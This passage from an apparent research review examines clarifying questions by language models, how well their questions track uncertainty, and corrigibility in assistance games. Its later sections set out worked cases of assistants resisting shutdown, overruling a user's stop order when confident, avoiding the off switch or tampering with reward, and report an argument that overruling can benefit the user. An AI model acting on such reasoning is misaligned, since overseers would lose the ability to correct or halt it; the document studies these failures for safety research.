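In all six experiments, the simulated user could see what the model was supposed to find out and was ready to answer. Real people may not know what they want, may misunderstand the question, or may leave after two questions. Training only with cooperative users does not reward a model for learning to handle those cases.

Li and colleagues tested one part of this problem by changing the model that played the user. The results hardly changed when a 7-billion-parameter model replaced GPT-4o. With a 3-billion-parameter model, CIGAsk's rate of asking on ambiguous requests fell from 87 to 46 percent, and its answer score fell from 79.5 to 67.7, slightly below the score with GPT-4o as the user and no reward for asking. The researchers checked eight of the small model's replies, and only one matched the intended reading of the request. When asked about an expense, for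 instance, the model named research and development instead of administrative costs.

Training therefore discouraged asking when the answers were poor, as it should according to the theory. But the user gave poor answers throughout, so the model could ask less often overall and never had to distinguish users who answer poorly from those who answer well.

How much unreliable answers matter depends on the penalties for asking and for making an error. In the shop, suppose two objects remain and a reply is wrong with probability e. Asking and then trusting the reply is worth 0.9 − 2e, so it beats guessing as long as fewer than 45 percent of replies are wrong. BACE's rule of asking would therefore still work with a fairly unreliable customer. But a single false reply would make its belief wrong, because the reply removes the right object from the list and the update rule never puts it back.

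A cooperative user can also make a question look better than it is. In one of Huang and colleagues' writing tasks, a simulated teacher wanted a mathematics plan for seven-year-olds, and the trained model asked how to structure lessons that "build on existing knowledge". The simulated teacher could answer by quoting a hidden procedure. A real teacher who asks for such a plan may be hoping that the assistant will work out the structure itself.

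## Whether models' questions track their own uncertainty

The training experiments mostly compared models' questions with annotators' labels or an oracle's choices, rather than with the models' own uncertainty. To test whether a model's questions track its uncertainty, researchers need to measure that uncertainty independently of the questions.

### Four measures of uncertainty

After the programmer mentions her full disk, the correct probabilities are 60 percent that she wants the old data deleted too and 40 percent that she wants only the temporary files deleted. Suppose a language model assigns those probabilities. Researchers could try to detect them by asking the model many times what she wants and counting how often the answers agree. If the model gives each answer with the probability it assigns to it, about 60 percent of its answers will be that she wants the old data deleted too.

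Training can break the link between how often a model gives an answer and how likely it thinks that answer is to be right. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60 percent chance of being right and another 40 percent, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one nothing. Choosing each answer in proportion to those chances earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points on average, while always choosing the likelier one earns 0.6. A fully trained model would therefore give the same answer every time, even if it still saw a 40 percent chance of being wrong. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that reward-maximizing training can concentrate much of a model's probability on a single output.

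Token probabilities are the chances that a model assigns to each possible next token as it answers. Reading them takes only one run, but they can hide a divided belief just as repeated answers can, because repeated answers are sampled from them. If the model reasons in writing first, they also reflect only the uncertainty that remains after the reasoning has settled on an interpretation. Researchers can correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant fitted to questions with known answers. This brings average confidence into line with average accuracy, but it may do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

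Researchers can ask the model in a separate prompt to state a probability for each reading, even when a company gives no access to token probabilities. However, asking hints that there is something to doubt, and the numbers the model writes may not be the ones that guide its actions. In the abstention experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence and confidence calculated from token probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was worse at predicting whether the answer was right, but each measure predicted whether a model would abstain even after accounting for the other, so a study using only one would have missed part of what predicted abstention.

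A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict something, such as confidence, from a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Using probes on Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues explained 58 percent of the variation in token confidence and 39 percent of the variation in stated confidence. They could explain almost none when they used activations from before the model had read the answer options, so the probes were not just detecting questions that sound hard.

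*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes, as a general check, training a second classifier on features of the prompt alone, such as its length, topic and keywords, and counting only the probe's advantage over this classifier as evidence about the model. A probe that outperforms this classifier may still have found information that the model never uses.

All four methods measure how divided or confident a model is, which is only part of what makes a question worth asking. A model could therefore ask at the right times even if its questions don't closely track any of these measures.

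### Asking about colored grids

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* compares when models ask questions with how consistent their answers are. In each round, a model saw three colored grids and a person's description of one of them, such as "Bottom left is bright pink". The researchers first made the model choose a grid five times and recorded how often its answers agreed. They then showed it the same round and told it to ask a question if it was uncertain. The table gives results on about 480 rounds.

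| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds on which it asked | 13% | 24% |
| Unaided accuracy, all rounds | 91% | 77% |
| Unaided accuracy, rounds on which it asked | 71% | 78% |
| Agreement among answers, all rounds | 99% | 91% |
| Agreement among answers, rounds on which it asked | 96% | 87% |

GPT-5-mini tended to ask when it would otherwise have been wrong. These figures imply that it asked on about 42 percent of the rounds it would otherwise have got wrong, compared with 13 percent if it had asked at random. It asked on 6 percent of rounds when the grids had very different colors and 17 percent when the colors were close. Qwen asked about equally often at every level of difficulty. It asked on about 23 percent of the rounds it would otherwise have got wrong, no more than if it had asked at random. Qwen did slightly better on the full collection of nearly 12,000 rounds,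 with an unaided accuracy of 63 percent on the rounds where it asked and 71 percent overall.

The evidence that GPT-5-mini's questions followed its uncertainty is weaker than the evidence that they followed difficulty. Its five answers nearly always agreed, even on rounds where it later asked. Comparing its answers may have failed to reveal its uncertainty, or the instruction to ask may have led it to detect problems it had missed when it had to choose. For Qwen, the researchers also checked token probabilities, which averaged 84 percent overall and 77 percent on the rounds where it asked. That gap is small, though slightly wider than the gap in agreement.

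Qwen's questions were also poor. One researcher read all 116 and judged only 42 percent relevant to the task. The rest included "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?" She answered the relevant questions and replied to the others with a clearer description. Qwen's accuracy on those rounds then fell from 78 to 74 percent, or four fewer correct answers, while agreement among its answers rose from 87 to 90 percent. So better timing alone would not have made these questions worthwhile.

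### Vague instructions and look-alike pieces

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* uses models' stated beliefs instead. In its puzzle game, a person who could see a target pattern told a model which of 24 pieces to place. The model could see the pieces but not the pattern. The researchers replayed recorded turns and had the models give a probability for every piece.

GPT-4.1's token probabilities averaged 97 percent for placements that were right 53 percent of the time, while its stated beliefs averaged 55 percent. The stated beliefs were therefore much closer to the actual accuracy on average, but they were hardly better at distinguishing wrong placements from right ones. Given one right and one wrong placement, either measure would be higher for the right one about 65 percent of the time.

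When the puzzle appeared as images, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5 percent of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2 percent and GPT-5 on 16.7 percent. All three models' beliefs were more spread out on turns where they asked than on turns where they placed a piece, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.39. The models also became steadily less likely to place a piece as their beliefs spread out. This trend overstates the link with asking because it counts every turn without a placement, including those without a question. GPT-5 placed no piece on 23 percent of image turns but asked on only 16.7 percent.

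Vague wording could produce the same correlations even if the beliefs had no effect on the questions, and the results cannot rule this out. The researchers rewrote instructions at four levels, from overspecified to vague. With each step toward vagueness, the newer models' beliefs spread out and the share of turns on which they placed a piece fell by about 24 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, that share fell by about 9 points per step.

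A second change kept the wording the same and added pieces that looked like the target. Accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, yet with images the models did not hold back more often. An asking habit based on wording would explain this, but so would a policy based on belief, because the models' stated beliefs hardly spread out. The models often moved most of their confidence from the right piece to a wrong one instead of dividing it among the look-alikes. With images, their favorite piece changed on 38 percent of turns, and in 79 percent of those cases the new favorite was one of the look-alikes. Because the models had failed to recognize the ambiguity, the test could not show what they would have done with a divided belief.

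This failure also limits what uncertainty tracking could achieve. The researchers calculated that if a model flagged a placement whenever its stated belief was more spread out than usual, it would catch 57 to 68 percent of wrong placements but also flag 41 to 48 percent of correct ones.

They then tested such flags on 210 people, who judged recorded moves. When the model's messages expressed doubt only on wrong moves, which required knowing the right piece, people accepted 36 percent of the wrong moves and 74 percent of the correct ones. When GPT-4.1's stated beliefs determined where the doubt appeared, people accepted 50 percent of the wrong moves and 60 percent of the correct ones. These messages expressed doubt rather than asking questions, but questions triggered by the same beliefs would often come at the same wrong moments.

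### Recognizing ambiguity and answering anyway

A model can also recognize an ambiguity and still not ask about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which annotators had labeled ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous ones. Adding passages from Wikipedia reduced the rate further.

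The recognition figures overstate how well the models detected ambiguity. A model that called every question ambiguous would recognize all the ambiguous ones, and most of the models did noticeably worse on clear questions. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, labeling about 90 percent of clear questions correctly but only 15 to 27 percent of ambiguous ones. Models more often attributed ambiguity to a name shared by several people or things, while people more often attributed it to unclear scope. For example, a question about where fighting took place in the First World War could be answered with a continent or a battle.

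The models also had little reason to ask, because they had been given a question to answer and nobody was there to reply to one of their own. An assistant following the theory would have answered too. The results show that being able to label a request ambiguous is not enough to make a model ask, but they do not show that it would ignore its uncertainty if someone could reply. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers and so teaches models to hide their awareness of ambiguity, but they did not test this by varying the training.

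### What people do

Tsvilodub and colleagues offer a human standard for comparison, with a formula fitted to their participants' choices. In the formula, the probability of asking depends on expected regret, which is how much a person stands to lose on average by taking the best available action now instead of the one they would choose with full information. This is the value of a question whose answer settles everything. The formula is

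P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (expected regret − c)))

where τ sets how sharply asking rises with regret and c is the level of regret at which people ask half the time. The fitted values were about 3.6 for τ and 0.18 for c.

In the bartender's case, naming the kind of drink the customer wants is worth 1, naming only the other kind is worth 0, and listing everything is worth 1 minus the burden of a long answer. The fitted burden was 0.32 for the long list and 0.11 for the short one. With the long list, when the bartender has no idea what the customer prefers, regret is 0.32 and the formula gives a 62 percent chance of asking. When he is fairly sure, regret is 0.17 and the chance is 49 percent. With the short list, naming everything is the best choice in both cases, so regret stays at 0.11 and the chance of asking at 44 percent. Versions of the formula without uncertainty, or without the burden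 of a long answer, fitted people's choices less well.

In the experiment with the cabinets, some scenarios involved worse mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Higher stakes raised people's ratings of asking by about 4 points out of 100 and lowered their ratings of acting immediately by about 7. These effects are modest compared with the 20-point rise when one option became two. People were also rating what they would do in imagined situations, and the researchers did not vary the burden of asking. Unlike this experiment, the three studies of models just described never varied the damage from a mistake, so they could not detect whether a model's questions respond to it.

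### Beliefs inside the network

A model's activations might reveal a belief that doesn't show up in its answers. The clearest example comes from *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), which studies small transformers trained to predict sequences from a process with hidden states. When there are three hidden states, each belief an ideal predictor could hold about the current state corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise form a fractal.

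The researchers looked for this pattern in the network's residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. A linear projection of the final activations closely reproduced it, although the network was trained only to predict the next symbol. That supports the theory that training on sequences with a hidden cause can lead a network to track that cause. But the hidden causes in this experiment were states of an artificial process, and the network had no person to ask and no decision to make.

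Evidence from full-size language models is less specific. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91 to 97 percent accuracy. Much of this information was in very few neurons (one each in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and three in Llama 3.1 8B), and the same neurons stood out on both sets of questions.

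The clear questions were rewrites of the ambiguous ones with a missing detail added, such as "in Russia" after "Who was the president in 1989?" A probe could therefore detect the extra words or length even if the model had not considered two meanings. The probes also became accurate within the first five layers, and by the second in Gemma, which fits detecting a difference in wording at least as well as it fits comparing meanings. Zhang and colleagues compared the probes with other methods of detecting ambiguity, but that does not rule out such cues. In a test on 1,000 mostly clear trivia questions, classifiers using only these neurons labeled 89 to 98 percent correctly, which is some evidence that they generalize beyond the pairs of questions.

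*FinInteract* (2026) gives the same warning about its own probes of Qwen models, because the financial questions it compares, with and without added context, differ in length and vocabulary as well as ambiguity. Probes of versions of the models without instruction tuning could also identify the type of ambiguity, scoring 0.71 and 0.74 against a baseline of 0.60, so some of the information the probes used came from pretraining.

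A probe for ambiguity could also miss requests that are general rather than ambiguous. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) tested invented words in short sentences. When a word had two senses and the sentence settled which one applied, the model's activations changed, especially in the middle layers. When a word was a broad term and the sentence narrowed it, the researchers found no such change, though they caution that the broad and narrow words may have been too similar for a difference to show. If the result holds, a model could process "remove the files we don't need" without distinguishing its possible meanings, and a probe trained on words with two senses would not flag the request.

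### Changing the activations

Probes show only correlations, but activation steering comes closer to testing causation. Researchers take the average difference between the model's activations in two kinds of case and add it to the activations while the model works on a new case.

Zhang and colleagues steered the models on ambiguous questions that the models had answered directly. The table shows how often the models then declined to answer or asked for clarification on AmbigQA, the set of factual questions that Su and Cardie also used.

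| Model | Steering one to three neurons | Steering all neurons in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.2% | 53.6% |

Steering the few neurons in the opposite direction made Llama answer 56 percent of the questions on which it had declined or asked for clarification, and made the other two models answer about 20 percent of theirs. The activations clearly affect what the models do. But the researchers counted refusals and clarifying questions together, so the figures do not show how often the models asked for clarification.

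The steering direction may also combine ambiguity with an inclination to decline. The researchers derived it by comparing ambiguous questions on which the model had declined or sought clarification with clear questions that it had answered, and they added text to each prompt to reinforce the desired style of response. If the direction does include that inclination, a model's declining when steered along it would be little evidence of what the model believes.

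The direction Kumaran and colleagues used has a similar weakness, but they did more to separate belief from action. Gemma 3 27B abstained on 28 percent of questions without steering, 66.5 percent with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7 percent with the strongest push toward high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues estimated that changes in the model's confidence accounted for 67 percent of steering's effect on abstention, and changes in the rule connecting confidence to abstention for 26 percent. These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured affects both confidence and abstention.

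Another part of their study comes closer to testing whether models ask for help. They told models to choose an answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, and otherwise to pick an option that meant seeking an oracle's advice. GPT-4o's choices depended about equally on the stated threshold and on the confidence it had shown earlier, so the model combined a belief with an instruction about when to act on it, though imperfectly. When its confidence was 80 percent, it sought advice half the time at a threshold of only 46 percent, where the instruction was to answer.

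Gemma hardly responded to the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma seek advice most reliably at the highest threshold. A model may therefore have a usable measure of its confidence and still not act on it under an ordinary prompt. The models never received any advice in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether they would have used it.

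*AmbiSteer* (2026) applies the method to questions about images when it may be unclear what the user is referring to. It compares an unmodified model with the same model given steering alone, only an instruction to seek clarification, or both. This design can separate the effect of steering from that of the instruction. Showing that a belief causes the questions would also require evidence that steering changes the model's belief about what the user meant, and not just its tendency to seek clarification.

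The folder example suggests a way to get that evidence. Researchers could pair one request, "clean up the project folder", with either a note that settles what the programmer wants or an equally long note that doesn't. Using only cases in which the model acted without asking, they could calculate a direction from the difference in activations between the two versions. If that direction represents uncertainty about her goal, adding it to the model's activations on new requests should make its stated probabilities more even and lead it to ask more. It should have little effect on asking when the old data is on another disk and her answer no longer matters. If the direction represents a general inclination to ask, adding it should increase asking in that case too. In the simulated shop, the researchers changed a belief directly, and the questions changed, but a separate program had supplied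 that belief.

### Reinforcement learning and confidence

Reinforcement learning can change how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, even if the pretrained model was well calibrated. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary training on right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. Such rewards do not penalize guessing or encourage the model to state its confidence accurately. The researchers added a scoring rule that rewards accurate confidence and proved that the combined reward favors models that are both accurate and well calibrated.

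The Brier score is one such rule. A model that states confidence q loses (1 − q)² if its answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected total reward is

p − [p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²]

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being correct, p, and it then equals p². A model that believes "both" with 60 percent probability earns 0.36 on average by answering "both" and stating 60 percent, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. Choosing the less likely answer and honestly stating 40 percent earns 0.16, so the model still has a reason to give the answer it thinks more likely.

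The proof covers scoring rules that limit how much the model can lose. A logarithmic penalty has no such limit, and adding it to the same reward can make training favor deliberate mistakes. Answering "both" at 60 percent confidence would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, would earn 0.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also found that training on checkable answers left models far too confident when they were wrong. They argue that the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, and they propose training the two separately. In their tests on mathematics and programming, this method matched GRPO's accuracy and had the best calibration of those compared. Their argument need not contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which is about which model earns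 the most reward rather than the updates made during training.

The choice of reward can also push confidence in either direction. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes some rewards that favor overconfidence and others that favor underconfidence, and its experiments tend to produce the corresponding bias. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that too much doubt also makes an assistant less useful, so even when mistakes are serious and a designer might prefer underconfidence, it is better in an assistance game to put that seriousness into the reward and keep the assistant's belief accurate.

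These experiments measured models' confidence in their answers, not whether they asked clarifying questions, so they are only indirect evidence about asking. If a model asks when its token probabilities are divided among several answers, training that concentrates those probabilities would make it ask less, though it might still hold a more accurate belief elsewhere in its activations. Hidden-goal training would also reward the model for using that belief, which ordinary right-or-wrong training does not. If a right answer adds 1 to the reward and a question subtracts 0.1, the model should ask whenever its best guess has less than a 90 percent chance of being right, so it gets more reward if it can tell whether its chance is above or below 90 percent. If the penalty stays fixed throughout training, the model gains nothing by distinguishing 50 percent from 70 percent, because it should ask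 in both cases.

It is unknown whether reinforcement learning caused any of the behavior in the studies that did not train models to ask, because developers have not disclosed how they trained most of the models. GPT-5-mini placed its questions better than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but the two models differ in far more than their rewards. Researchers can probe and steer open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, but they cannot reconstruct the rewards used to train them from the weights.

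## Whether a model that asks will also accept correction

In the Off-Switch Game, a truthful answer to a question and a well-judged veto are equally valuable to the assistant, because either one shows whether the programmer wants the deletion. But an assistant asks when it is unsure, and it still decides what to do with the answer. An order to stop may come when the assistant is confident, has asked nothing and is halfway through the job. A model that asks when it should could therefore still ignore an order to stop.

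### An order to stop as evidence

An assistant that only maximises expected reward treats "stop" as evidence about what the programmer wants. In the file example, a wanted deletion is worth 10, an unwanted one −20 and stopping 0, so deleting pays whenever the probability that she wants it is above two thirds. Suppose she gives the wrong order 5 percent of the time, in either direction, and she says "stop":

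| Belief before the order | Belief after the order | Value of deleting anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.11 | −16.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | −10.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | +5.2 |

The assistant that started with a belief of 0.99 does better, by its own calculation, to delete the files even after she has told it not to. Waiting for her leads to a different result from acting at once only when she says "stop", so an assistant gains from waiting only if it would obey. At a belief of 0.99, deferring therefore beats acting only if she errs less than about 2 percent of the time. At that error rate, her order lowers the belief to exactly two thirds.

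Asking first can make the assistant less willing to stop. Suppose it believes with probability 0.7 that the user wants some files deleted, and each of her messages has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. It asks whether she wants them deleted, she says yes, and the probability rises to 0.98. If she then says "stop", the two messages cancel out and the probability returns to 0.7, so the assistant deletes the files. If it hadn't asked, "stop" would have lowered the probability to 0.11, and the assistant would have stopped.

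That result depends on the assistant treating both messages as equally reliable reports of one unchanging goal. A person who says "stop" after saying yes has often noticed something in between. If the assistant assumed that only 1 percent of such orders were wrong, its belief would fall to 0.31 and it would stop. Whether it accepts the correction therefore depends on how it models the programmer, which we could not learn from its record of asking good questions.

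### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The two groups disagree about whether uncertainty over human goals can make an AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people redirect it or shut it down.

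Arbital considers an AI that gives equal probability to three possible goals. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that thinks a programmer is equally likely to want her files sorted by project, by date or by client. It starts sorting them by project, and she reaches for the off switch. The assistant concludes that "by project" was wrong, which leaves the other two at 50 percent each. If the right order is worth 10 and a wrong one −2, guessing between them has an expected value of 4. If the assistant shuts down and she sorts the files herself, more slowly, the result is worth 6, so shutting down is the better of the two options.

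Arbital objects that the assistant could instead avoid being shut down, learn which order she wants, and then sort the files. If it can find out by studying her other folders, and doing so reduces the value of the outcome by 1, this option is worth 9. The uncertainty that was supposed to make it shut down now gives it a reason to keep running and learn more. The assistant may resist shutdown even before it has learned the order, because it can foresee that it will know enough later.

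Designers could not prevent this by making the goal impossible to learn. The assistant had a reason to shut down only because what she does depends on what she wants, which means the assistant can learn what she wants by watching her. If it could learn nothing more, it would act on the average of the remaining goals, like the robot left alone with its paperclips and staples.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the objection with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color, but is unsure which color that is. The AI would have good reason to ask about colors whenever it was unsure, but no answer would stop it from making paperclips.

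*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds a related failure in an Off-Switch Game that lasts 100 rounds. The robot proposes an action, and the human tells it to shut off. In a one-round game it would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better to do nothing for a moment and then propose something else, because shutting off would lose the value of asking about other actions. The post repairs this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which blocks the action but leaves the robot on. A human who chooses "shut off" when "wait" was available tells the robot that it has nothing better to offer. The repair again assumes that she chooses correctly, and mistakes become more likely as the plans she must judge get longer.

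The post also describes an agent that acts without asking when it is fairly sure, but still shuts off when told to. This agent may be more desirable than one that always asks, since a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be nearly useless. Under a strict reading of the Off-Switch Game, though, the agent's unannounced actions would be incorrigible.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a formal impossibility result for agents that only maximise expected reward under their beliefs. The result assumes that shutdown yields zero reward forever, that the reward function mistakenly gives some catastrophic states a positive score, and that the agent can tamper with its reward to lock it at more than twice the normal maximum. Under those conditions, more accurate beliefs about hidden facts give the agent no reason to choose shutdown, because staying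 on yields more reward whatever the facts are.

### When the assistant's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates the objection with a programming error. A human recommends an action, and a robot decides whether to take it. The robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10 percent of games, a sign error in the programming makes the robot believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

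The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends. But by its estimate the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and both are better than the safe action or shutting down, so nothing the human communicates about θ can change its choice. In the 5 percent of games where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This lowers her average payoff by 2.5, which is more than she can gain from all the other games combined.

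Carey then tried several repairs:

| Design | What happens | Expected value for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to obey the off switch | Faulty robot ignores it | Negative |
| Robot must obey the switch | Faulty robot shuts down | 0.9 |
| Must obey, but can avoid situations where the switch works | Faulty robot avoids them | Negative |
| Large reward for shutting down | Robot shuts down even when it works properly | 0 |
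| Shutdown pays what the robot expected to earn by continuing, and avoiding the switch costs a little | Faulty robot shuts down | Positive |
| Same payment, but avoiding the switch brings a small gain | Faulty robot avoids it | Negative |

In 2015, Soares and colleagues set out requirements for corrigibility. A system should have a reason to shut down when told, no reason to prevent the order or trigger it itself, and no reason to build helpers that would disobey. Carey shows that a robot with a wrong reward function can violate all of these requirements, even after these repairs.

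The file example shows the same weakness without a sign error. Suppose the assistant believes that the programmer wants the deletion with probability 0.99, when the evidence supports only 0.7. She says "stop", and she gives the wrong order 5 percent of the time. The assistant expects to gain 5.2 by deleting the files, but the true expectation is a loss of 16.7. A wrong estimate of her error rate also causes harm. If 0.99 is right but she errs 1 percent of the time rather than the 5 percent the assistant assumes, her order should lower the probability that she wants the deletion to one half. Deleting the files then loses 5 on average.

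Testing the robot's model first may not reveal such errors. Carey considers a robot that follows instructions for a trial period and starts acting independently only if its model predicted them accurately. If the robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action, its predictions will look perfect, and it may then choose the bad action every time. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, that works even if other parts of the system are wrong, and that the robot has no incentive to remove. Carey considers it quite feasible to describe such a system within an assistance game, so he is criticizing the reliance on uncertainty alone.

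### Two replies

Defenders of assistance games can accept that a fully informed assistant stops deferring but deny that this is a problem, because an assistant that has learned the right goal does no harm, on average, by acting on it. If the belief of 0.99 is accurate and the programmer errs 5 percent of the time, acting yields 9.7 on average and waiting for her yields 9.4, so she is better off with the assistant that overrules her. In the sorting example, she gets a result worth 9 instead of 6.

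This reply covers the case where nobody needs an off switch. Carey describes the switch as a protection for when every other assurance has failed. A programmer who sees her assistant confidently deleting files has no independent proof that its confidence is justified. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) also questions whether there is a single right goal to learn. Assistance games assume that a person's values form a utility function, which Spizzirri considers a moral commitment presented as a modelling choice. He argues that a specification becomes dangerous when it stops updating from the people it governs. An assistant that treats the programmer's goal as fixed could interpret a change of mind as a mistake.

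The other reply is that an assistant with a wide enough prior will keep deferring, because it will give some probability to being wrong about her. If its belief of 0.99 is accurate, obeying her leaves the assistant about 0.3 worse off on average. If the right belief is 0.7, obeying leaves it 5.35 better off. A chance of roughly 5 percent that the right belief is 0.7 is therefore enough to make obedience the better policy. This is a more promising basis for deference than ordinary uncertainty about files, because the assistant can be nearly certain what she wants and still allow that it may have misjudged her.

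However, the assistant has to remain in doubt as it learns. Each correct prediction about the programmer is a reason to reduce its doubt, and after a year of predicting her well, it could reasonably reduce that doubt below 5 percent. The prior also has to include the actual error. Carey's faulty robot had the correct prior over θ but gave no probability to a sign error, so no amount of evidence could have raised that probability. Carey points out that reasoning over every possible world and goal is intractable, so designers have to use approximations, which can contain errors of their own.

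Arbital proposes a stronger requirement, that an AI expect its own conclusions to be worse than people's even after it has taken their objections into account. It is hard to explain why the AI would not include that fact in its reasoning and then trust the new conclusion. Arbital compares this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that whichever of two cities he chooses will turn out to be the wrong one. It offers the comparison as a possible research direction, not a solution.

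*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent is "shutdown aligned" if four conditions hold. These include that the agent can control whether it shuts down, that it knows what the human has observed, and that the human never requests shutdown when it isn't needed. In the operating-system example from Garber and colleagues, only the user could see which version her computer ran, so the assistant lacked information that the proof requires.

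### Later theory

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a step in which the robot learns what the human wants. She first tells it which options she prefers, such as which of two risotto recipes. The robot uses these choices to estimate her utility for each option and how uncertain that estimate is. It then carries out a new option, keeps the existing one or leaves the decision to her. She is boundedly rational, which here means that her comparisons are noisy.

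They prove the following about deferring to her:

| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | No worse than acting | Always optimal |
| Boundedly rational human | Never optimal | Optimal only if the information is worth more than her mistakes |

A robot will defer to a fallible human only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will defer. If leaving the decision to the human has a drawback, a robot that is certain never defers, even if the human is perfectly rational.

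Learning reduces deference under their formula. Suppose the robot expects a new option to be worth 1 more than the existing one, and the noise on each option has a standard deviation of 1. If the robot's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2, deferring is worth about 1.26 and acting is worth 1. If learning reduces that uncertainty to 0.5 without changing the robot's best guess or the human's reliability, deferring is worth only 0.80, while acting is still worth 1.

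In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that used only its single best estimate never deferred, while three robots that represented uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues equate the first robot with an ordinary neural network and conclude that designers should avoid models without a measure of uncertainty. That conclusion is too strong for a language model trained by policy gradient, which can learn to wait whenever a certain kind of request appears, without estimating a utility or calculating whether to defer as their robot does. The proofs also assume that both sides know the correct prior and how noisy the human's choices are, but Benavoli and colleagues say that a shared prior is unlikely in real applications.

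Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, ask whether a person can redirect an assistant that starts with the wrong belief. They use "corrigible" to mean this ability, not shutdown. A person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. Once two blocks are in place, the person places one and the robot places the last. The first shape needs both remaining blocks on the side, while the second needs one on the side and one on top, in either order.

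Suppose she wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 20 percent. She places her block on the side. A robot that assumes she is thinking only about the building task calculates that someone who wanted the second shape would make the same move half the time. The probability it gives the first shape rises only to one third, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If that probability starts below one third, no available move lets her prevent this, however rational the robot thinks she is.

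The robot does better if it assumes that she chooses her move to guide it. Someone who wanted the second shape could just as easily have placed her block on top, so a block on the side now identifies the first shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies in what they call action-separable games, where each goal has its own signalling actions and signalling does not reduce the reward. A single move is enough to correct the robot as long as it started with some belief in her goal.

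The proof applies in the limit where both players are perfectly rational and the true goal is among those the robot considers. Lazarski and Fisac argue that this kind of robot is more responsive to people even when its model of them is inaccurate. Responsiveness can also cause mistakes. If a person wants the second shape but places her first block on the side without trying to signal, the robot will finish the first shape. Words such as "stop" make corrections easier to distinguish from ordinary work, if the assistant interprets them as corrections.

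### Correction and scope in language models

None of the six experiments that trained models on hidden goals tested whether learning to ask changed how a model responded to an order to stop. They measured questions and task success. If no simulated user tells the model to stop during training, the reward does not constrain how the model responds when a real user does.

Adding interruptions to hidden-goal training would reward obedience only when the theory recommends it. If simulated programmers gave mistaken orders 5 percent of the time, the best policy would be to overrule them whenever the model was confident enough about the goal. To make the model stop even then, a designer could subtract 6 points for acting against an order, which is more than the 5.2 points the confident assistant expects to gain. The penalty would give the model a reason to obey that doesn't depend on its uncertainty,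 but also a reason to avoid receiving orders.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to respect a user's edits and prompted it to ask questions. Because OpenAI treated asking and accepting correction separately, its work doesn't show whether either behavior affects the other.

AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, learned from players' corrections although it couldn't ask questions in words. Nobody tested whether it would stop building when told to, so this isn't evidence that it would submit to correction.

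Asking and correction can also replace each other, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking once users could correct its answers. That is sensible when mistakes are reversible, but it means that a drop in questions is a poor measure of how willing a model is to accept correction. Questions may also make people less watchful, as Zheng and colleagues found. Even a model that obeyed every correction would then receive fewer of the corrections it needed.

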